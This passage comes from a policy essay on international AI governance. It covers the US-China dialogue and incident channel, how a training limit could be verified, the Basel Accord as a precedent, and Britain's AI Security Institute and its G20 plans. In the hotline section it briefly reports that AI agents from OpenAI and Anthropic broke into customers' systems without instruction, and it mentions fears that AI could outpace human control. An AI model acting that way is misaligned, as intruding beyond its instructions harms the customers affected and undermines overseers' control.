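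The American pledge will therefore be easier to audit than the French one, but a compliance committee can exist without ever stopping a release. France and its partners could make the Paris Call similarly easy to audit by setting a date for the public repository of test results. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be an obvious choice.

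## Whether the United States and China can agree on rules

The United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call but have been holding their own talks on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say they also agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Neither government has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

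### What the two leaders agreed

In November 2024, six months after the two countries' first AI talks, held in Geneva, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. It adds that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, mainly because of who had staffed them.

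After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything.

The September agreement is better documented. The White House published the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council issued a nearly identical passage the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both texts set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.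 The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

The fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. By 17 November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

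The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November is less well documented. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but admitted that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major operation should begin without a human. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the second.

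Both accounts of Shenzhen come from American television interviews. AsiaOne quotes no Chinese official on the military understanding and mentions no written text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

| Meeting in 2026 | Outcome on AI | Who announced it | Written text |
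|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry | None signed |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | White House and China's State Council | Two parallel statements |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in major military decisions | Trump and Bessent, in interviews | None reported |

### Minimum guardrails and Trump's rejection of global rules

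On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 29 September he had said that he did not want to govern AI with Xi either, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. That earlier remark makes it hard to reconcile his two statements in Shenzhen by supposing that he objected only to worldwide rules.

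A better explanation is that Trump rejects rules on building AI, whoever proposes them, but accepts arrangements for handling an emergency or a war. Neither a hotline nor a promise about military decisions restricts what OpenAI can train. Michael Kratsios made a similar distinction in September when he supported dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under an order Trump signed in June, the government asks American developers to submit some frontier models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, but developers can refuse. Officials could compare testing methods with China without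 obliging any developer to use them.

China's position is also unclear. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet Xi urged safeguards at the summit that same day, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Beijing risks little by calling for safeguards while Washington is refusing limits, so Xi's call doesn't show what China would give up to get them.

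### Chip controls and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump had earlier loosened controls, according to Brookings, by letting American companies sell China more advanced chips if the US government got a share of the revenue. One objection, in a Reagan Foundation commentary, was that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, reportedly could not make comparable chips for some time. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* reports that Trump's cabinet was divided over how to respond to a scandal about advanced chips reaching China.

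The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own chips. This matters for safety as well as trade, because American export records will be a less reliable guide to China's computing power if China makes more of its own chips.

Bessent insists that competition will not affect the military understanding, but it could easily affect a limit on training. A freeze at current levels would preserve America's large lead in computing power, so Beijing could reasonably see it as another export control.

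The two countries also disagree over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier. Developers routinely distil their own models, but both American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

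Distillation makes American developers less willing to accept limits because rivals can copy part of their progress at a fraction of the cost. It can also spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. Chinese developers, however, may see an American campaign against distillation as another attempt to stop them from catching up. An agreement could require each government to act against fraudulent accounts used for distillation, but investigators would struggle to prove where a model's training data came from.

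Each government therefore fears being the only one to hold back. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each sees the other as the problem. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned in September that if America over-regulated AI, "we'll lose the race to China". If each government would accept limits as long as the other did, they are in a stag hunt, and better information could help. But Trump said the next day that America was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way. A president who mainly wants to stay ahead would have little use for a limit, even if China were certain to obey it. Voters may be more open to one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

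### Subjects that need little checking

Governments can most easily trust a promise that the other side would want to keep anyway. Human control of nuclear weapons is the clearest example. A government that let an AI model decide when to launch would risk its own destruction through a software error, so the Lima statement on human control could work without inspectors. However, a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for this purpose in the 1980s.

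A hotline also needs little verification, because each side decides what to report. It could be useful soon. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had broken into customers' systems without being instructed to, according to KSL. If an American agent did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. The warning would help only if Beijing believed it, and Beijing might not, because a government caught spying would also say that its software had malfunctioned.

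A channel for talks also works only if both governments use it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

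China could also suspend the AI talks if its relations with the United States worsen. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in the earlier talks China treated AI dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States treated it as a specialised security matter. If Beijing values the talks as a sign of good relations, it has a reason to stop them when tensions rise, which is when a hotline is most needed.

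Both governments also want to keep dangerous tools away from criminals and terrorists. They could warn each other about particular groups, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Inspectors could check the screening by placing test orders. Agreement on open-weight models would be harder to reach. Bessent complains that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, but a ban on releasing such models would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Each government would presumably also want to keep hacking tools for its own spies.

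Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation of this kind should exist alongside competition. Starting with easy subjects may build trust, but these subjects are easy largely because they restrict neither side very much. A working hotline would therefore be weak evidence that the two countries could agree to limit training.

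### What inspectors could and could not see

A limit on training would need verification, and large training runs are at least hard to hide. A treaty might, for example, ban runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them running for three months to reach that limit. With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites could spot the building and its power supply, and factory and export records would give a rough count of the chips.

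Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, since a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the record matched the snapshots. This would require changes to the chips' software and a way to stop inspectors from stealing the model. The United States and the Soviet Union feared spying too. They relied largely on satellites to check their 1972 missile limits and accepted inspectors at each other's missile sites only in a 1987 treaty.

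Better training methods would make any such limit harder to enforce. If developers learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, about 3,200 chips would be enough, and these could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. The governments would have to lower the limit regularly and inspect more sites each time. A Chinese company can also rent computing power in Malaysia and train a model there, so inspectors would need access to countries that were not party to the original agreement.

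Inspectors could not find every copy of a finished model. They also could not easily learn what researchers had discovered about training methods, although a discovery might be worth more than thousands of chips.

The military understanding would be even harder to check. An observer could see an officer approve a strike without knowing whether the officer had weighed the decision or just accepted the software's recommendation. Engineers could also remove the approval step overnight. Automating ordinary combat offers an obvious advantage in speed, unlike automating nuclear launch, so each side would have more reason to suspect the other of cheating.

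### The Basel Accord on bank capital

Bank regulation is a useful precedent because two governments agreed first and brought in a reluctant third. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes mainly from its owners and can absorb losses. Requiring more capital makes banks safer but raises their costs, so foreign banks with less capital can undercut them. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital and told regulators to seek similar rules abroad. A committee of central bankers and supervisors in Basel, Switzerland, had discussed capital rules for years without agreeing on a common minimum.

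In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint standard for bank capital. They could apply it to foreign banks that wanted to expand in New York and London, and Japanese banks needed access to both cities. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards the requirement. In July 1988 supervisors from 12 countries endorsed the Basel Accord. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets from the end of 1992. The accord was not a treaty, and each country put it into effect through its own rules.

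In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), the political scientist Ethan Kapstein sees the accord as a solution to a shared problem. Regulators everywhere wanted safer banks but feared losing business to other countries. They had come to similar views about how to measure a bank's risks, and American and British market power then overcame the remaining resistance.

Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors give a less flattering account in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998). They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about the banks' behaviour without putting the banks at a disadvantage. Making foreign banks follow the same rule achieved both aims, largely at Japan's expense. On this view, Japan did not gain from the accord but joined because exclusion from New York and London would have been worse.

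The evidence on who paid is mixed. John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 per cent in total around 14 announcements connected with the accord, which is hard to reconcile with a large transfer away from them. But his result can't show what Congress intended, and the concession Japan won may explain some of the gain. In both accounts, Japan agreed to the accord because two governments could jointly close markets it needed.

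### Where the comparison with AI fails

No two governments have that kind of leverage over AI. The United States and Britain were allies, whereas the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are each other's main rivals. If Washington and its allies tried to treat China as they had treated Japan, they could refuse it chips, but they have already refused it the best ones and China is developing its own. They could also close their markets to Chinese models, but a ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce. China has even less to withhold from American developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there.

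Supervisors could also work out a bank's capital ratio from accounts that auditors already checked. AI has no equivalent measure of danger, and the nearest substitute, computing power, is a rough one. Even the simpler banking rule had loopholes that let banks reduce the capital they needed by moving loans off their books, and regulators had to revise the accord.

Banks had more than four years to comply with the accord, while a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. Regulators had also seen many banks fail, so they had a good idea of what they were trying to prevent.

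The dispute between Kapstein and his critics still helps to explain the AI talks. Oatley and Nabors read the Basel Accord as a way to put a burden on a competitor, and China has reason to read any standard drafted in Washington the same way. A fixed limit on computing power is much more likely to raise that suspicion than a common definition of an AI incident.

### What other states can prepare

Other governments can't set a limit on frontier training by themselves, but they can prepare terms for the United States and China to adopt. Similarly, when American and British regulators negotiated common bank capital rules in 1987, they could build on the Bank of England's method of weighting banks' assets by risk, which it had used since 1980.

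The most obvious opportunity for agreement is the meaning of "incident", which the September texts do not define. The EU and California already list the kinds of harm that developers must report. A group of smaller countries could combine these lists, use them for their own warnings and find out which categories produce too many false alarms. The United States and China could then adopt the parts that worked. They would probably accept a definition from a neutral group more readily than one from Pax Silica or the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

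States that rent out computing power, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, could require data centres to identify large customers and record how much computing each one uses. These records would help enforce American chip controls now, so Chinese customers may object, but inspectors would also need them to verify any later limit on training. Several countries could test methods like Shavit's on their own public computers without having to negotiate with a rival.

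None of this would make Trump or Xi want a limit. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A serious accident could suddenly make them more interested in rules, and they would then have little time to invent definitions and inspection methods.

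## Britain's attempt to lead on both safety and growth

Britain has already done much of what other countries could do to prepare an agreement between the United States and China. It tests frontier models, has hosted a summit and will chair the G20 in 2027. It also wants American data centres. Since 2023, three prime ministers have argued that Britain can lead on both AI safety and growth. All three have funded testing, but none has passed a law that binds frontier developers.

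### Testing without regulating

By 2022 the Conservative government had chosen what it called a "pro-innovation" approach, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy. It told existing regulators to oversee uses of AI lightly. The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with diagnostic software, but nobody would supervise the developer of the underlying model.

In April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. In November, when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the world's first AI safety institute. Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Just before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted that neither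 the meeting nor the institute would deliver an international regulatory framework, but that both could be important first steps.

Sunak's decision to study AI risks before regulating was reasonable in 2023, when few officials anywhere could tell a good safety test from a bad one. It has become harder to defend as the institute has learned more.

### The turn towards growth in 2025

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding regulation for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Its first big AI policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, focused on growth instead. The plan made 50 recommendations, and Keir Starmer's government said it would take all of them forward. They included a twentyfold increase in public AI computing capacity by 2030 and "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and power sooner.

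The investor Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, had earlier helped to set up the safety taskforce and organise the Bletchley summit. He saw no contradiction between the two jobs, and his plan recommended continued support for the institute. But it also called for all regulators to report on how they had encouraged innovation, and it set no comparable deadline for a law on frontier models.

Britain's change of emphasis became clearer in February 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration and, three days later, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the exclusion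 of bias from the AI Security Institute's work. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services.

The name change affected the institute's work on frontier models less than some critics feared. Its best-known document since then, the letter of November 2026, is about losing control of AI, a broader concern than crime.

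Critics disagree about why Britain stayed out of the Paris declaration. Many journalists thought Starmer wanted to please Donald Trump and avoid tariffs. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, from Queen Mary University of London, calls that explanation convenient and looks for the cause in Britain's own policy, which had long treated AI as a source of growth. The two explanations are compatible, and the Action Plan, published a week before Trump took office, supports the second. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that refusing to sign could damage the country's credibility on safe AI.

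### The AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out Labour's plans for Parliament, the government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models but did not list a bill. In November 2024, Kyle said one would come within a year. By June 2025 he was planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the next parliamentary session, but nearly two and a half years after the King's Speech there is still no bill.

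Ministers had some good reasons to hesitate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites disagreement about which risks are most pressing, uncertainty about what future systems will do, and how much more developers know than governments. These are strong arguments against writing detailed technical limits into law, but weak ones against requiring developers to hand over information, since that would reduce governments' ignorance.

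Others think light regulation has helped, and City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* quotes a supporter's view that Britain's more "laissez-faire approach" is seen to have attracted investment. British AI companies raise more per inhabitant than French ones, but London also has more venture capital than Paris. A law on frontier models would affect very few start-ups.

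Experts convened by Oxford researchers argued that Britain should legislate quickly to secure a leading position, and that its frontier AI bill needed international scope because developers and their models' effects cross borders (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*). Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* gives another reason to legislate early. A single regulator for the underlying models could give Britain more ways to exert influence abroad and spare businesses from overlapping rules. A recruitment firm, for instance, would not have to investigate a fault in a model that only the developer can repair.

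### What the Tech Prosperity Deal promised

During Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. At the same time, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in British AI and related infrastructure. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of this over four years and Google for £5 billion over two.

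The headline total mixes different kinds of spending. Only about half of Microsoft's figure was capital investment, such as buildings and chips, and the rest was for running its British operations. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the companies would have spent without the deal. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in the same week and paused it seven months later. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had also worked for Meta, complained that the deal would leave Britain more dependent on American technology.

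The British and American governments agreed to work together on "pro-innovation" AI frameworks and to promote exports of both countries' AI. They also agreed that Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop better ways to measure models, study the most advanced capabilities and exchange staff. American officials could cite this text, like the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, to argue against a British law on frontier AI.

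The memorandum is not legally binding. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement from May 2025, so cooperation on AI became tied to disputes over tax and food.

### American pressure over taxes and online safety

In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology talks. American officials were frustrated with Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards.

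Britain's digital services tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises about £800 million a year, mostly from American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries with such taxes and to restrict their access to American chips. The threat to chip supplies was serious for Britain because the government was planning a twentyfold increase in computing capacity. The Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom fine platforms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, and American politicians accuse it of censoring Americans.

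Britain kept both the tax and the Act, and Ofcom continued to enforce the Act against American firms. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Elon Musk's network X after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children. X restricted the feature within days. British regulators can therefore still change how an American AI product behaves, at least when the demand is narrow and most voters find the behaviour repellent.

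The dispute is limited evidence of how an AI law would affect Britain, because Washington was not complaining about one. The suspension also did not cancel the companies' own investment plans. But it does show that the harm from regulating companies need not come from the companies themselves. A tax on search engines held up joint research on quantum computers, and a law on testing frontier models could hold up something equally unrelated. British ministers can estimate what compliance would cost Google, but they have no good way to estimate how Trump might respond.

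Abandoning a rule under pressure from Washington may not win Britain lasting goodwill either. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States. Four months later, Trump ended the talks again over a television advertisement.

Some of Britain's concessions to the United States are also invisible, because a minister who drops a clause in case Washington objects leaves no record of a threat. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that Labour was delaying its AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. If that is right, the delay has been the largest concession so far.

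### How Burnham changed his mind

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, found that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, even though the American order that cut off Anthropic's models had caused panic among foreign experts. Advisers told the Financial Times that they wanted to move away from a "US-centric" strategy. UnHerd (2026) asked who Britain could turn to instead, since the United States and China together dominate AI.

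Burnham began by reorganizing government. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) describes how he broke up the technology department, made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister in the Cabinet and put the institute under a new taskforce that reports to Burnham. This gave the institute's staff a shorter route to the prime minister.

In September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports. He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it was America's closest ally, was rebuilding ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

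According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Burnham's visit also produced an AI defence partnership with the United States. The partnership may protect Britain's access to American models, but it leaves little of the plan to be less US-centric. It also makes it harder for Britain to present itself to Beijing as an "honest broker". Britain could still be a broker while being closer to the United States, provided China found it useful, but Singapore and Switzerland have fewer American ties to explain.

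### The institute's letter

On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He had the letter published the next day and quoted it to a committee of senior MPs. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reproduces its main claims. The directors wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be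 enough for much more capable systems.

The directors can judge this better than most officials because their staff test models before public release. They gave a warning rather than a forecast, and a lack of proof that the models are safe does not show that they are dangerous. Even so, a government body has told its prime minister that it does not know whether the products he wants more of can be kept under control. Earlier ministers could say they were waiting for the institute to understand the risks.

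Burnham was also reacting to a cyberattack that had taken services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, and told MPs that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### The four guardrails

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts them in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, which the table below paraphrases and compares with existing rules.

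| Guardrail | What exists now | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Developers' own safety frameworks | No known method guarantees this for much more capable models |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Legal duties in the EU and California | Agreeing what counts as an incident |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States, legal powers in the EU | Who has a right to see unreleased models |
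| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Broad G20 support for the benefits | Whether to restrict open-weight models |

Incident reporting is again the easiest subject to agree on. The guardrail on control sounds the most important and would be the hardest to apply. If the institute is right about present techniques, no developer could honestly certify that a much more powerful model meets this guardrail. Governments would then have to decide whether the developer may continue anyway, and none of the four guardrails settles that.

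The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's Miami summit later in December. It will also offer its expertise to other countries and to the companies. A health ministry in Nairobi, for example, could learn how to check a chatbot's safeguards in Swahili before buying it, but would not see the institute's findings on unreleased models. The latest Budget added £500 million for purposes including frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools and hospitals, so only part of it will pay for this work.

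### International principles before a British law

Burnham plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This would avoid giving developers another set of national rules to follow. It would also protect Britain's access to the best models, if the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, is right.

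OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in the EU and California, so the experience of those two places only modestly supports Reynolds's fear. But neither place requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and a developer would lose less by leaving Britain because its market is much smaller than the EU's.

Ministers rarely mention the drawback of making a British AI bill wait for a G20 agreement. The G20 works by consensus, and its most powerful member, the United States, rejects global rules on AI, so Trump can delay the bill without objecting to it. Britain would also be asking others to accept independent checks that its own institute has no legal right to carry out. The government's proposed powers to inspect AI companies under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would partly fill that gap, if Parliament passes them and ministers are willing to use them.

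Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A country that hasn't settled these questions can chair a negotiation, but it will find it hard to write the first draft, which is where a chair has the most influence.

### Gordon Brown's summit in 2009

ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did the last time Britain chaired the G20. Brown hosted the leaders in London in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, mainly through the International Monetary Fund, and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulation. Tougher bank capital rules followed in 2010.

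Brown had three advantages besides energy and a good command of detail. The crisis had already happened, so no one needed persuading that it was possible. The new American president, Barack Obama, wanted an agreement. Many of the leaders in the room also had large banks to save in their own countries. When the Financial Stability Board first listed the world's most important banks in 2011, it named 29 in 12 countries. Seven of the G20's 19 member countries had at least one, and Britain had four.

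Frontier AI is far more concentrated than banking, mostly in the United States and China. The G20 leaders who signed the London communiqué were promising to act on banks that their own regulators supervised. Most leaders who sign a Manchester Compact would be promising to restrain companies in other countries. They might sign more readily for that reason, but their promises would be worth less.

The other members also have something at stake, because a cyberattack can reach Jakarta as easily as London. But a government will naturally respond to an attack by repairing its own systems, which needs no treaty. In 2009, by contrast, a government that rescued only its own banks could still be ruined by the failure of a foreign one, so every country had a reason to care how the others regulated their banks. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*,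 argue that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction becomes too great. The attack on the pensions department was serious enough to prompt a British prime minister to act, but it has not prompted the US government to do so.

The comparison does offer Burnham one useful model, the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal power over any bank. Its members agree on standards, apply them through national regulators and review one another's progress. A similar body for AI could start with incident reports and test methods. It would not need a treaty, but it would depend on national regulators with authority over developers, which most G20 members, including Britain, do not yet have.

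### What Britain can influence

Britain has gained influence through its expertise. The institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024 so that other governments and companies could use it. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute's staff had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. Those fixes benefit people everywhere who use the models, and they did not require a law. The institute has also influenced Britain's prime minister.

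This kind of influence lasts as long as developers find it useful. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix a flaw that might help someone make a weapon. A finding that a profitable model should be delayed for six months would be a harder test of the relationship. The institute could do nothing if the company refused, because its staff can advise on rules but cannot make them.

Britain has much less influence over binding rules, and the Compact alone will probably not change that. Krasodomski (2026) thinks, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China on board. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that in September the White House was planning to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The United States has signed mild, voluntary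 texts at New Delhi and Chapel Hill, so it might well sign another in Manchester. China has repeatedly called for safeguards and would lose little by signing too. The most likely result is therefore a declaration that both countries support, with a shared definition of an incident and perhaps common testing methods, but no power to stop a release.

A smaller group of countries could go further. Norway and Finland began an initiative on international control of AI in September, and more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, have joined, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance such cooperation. These countries could together refuse to buy models that had not passed an agreed test, which would give developers a commercial reason to take part. To apply that condition to private as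 well as public customers, each country would need a law, which Britain lacks.

Burnham is also short of time. He accepts that the world cannot wait for the Manchester summit, which is almost a year away, and Barker (2026) suspects in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically. Burnham could try to settle the definition of an incident at the Geneva summit in June and leave the harder question of who may inspect an unreleased model to the leaders in Manchester. South Korea, which already has a law on frontier AI, takes over the G20 in 2028 and could continue any unfinished work.
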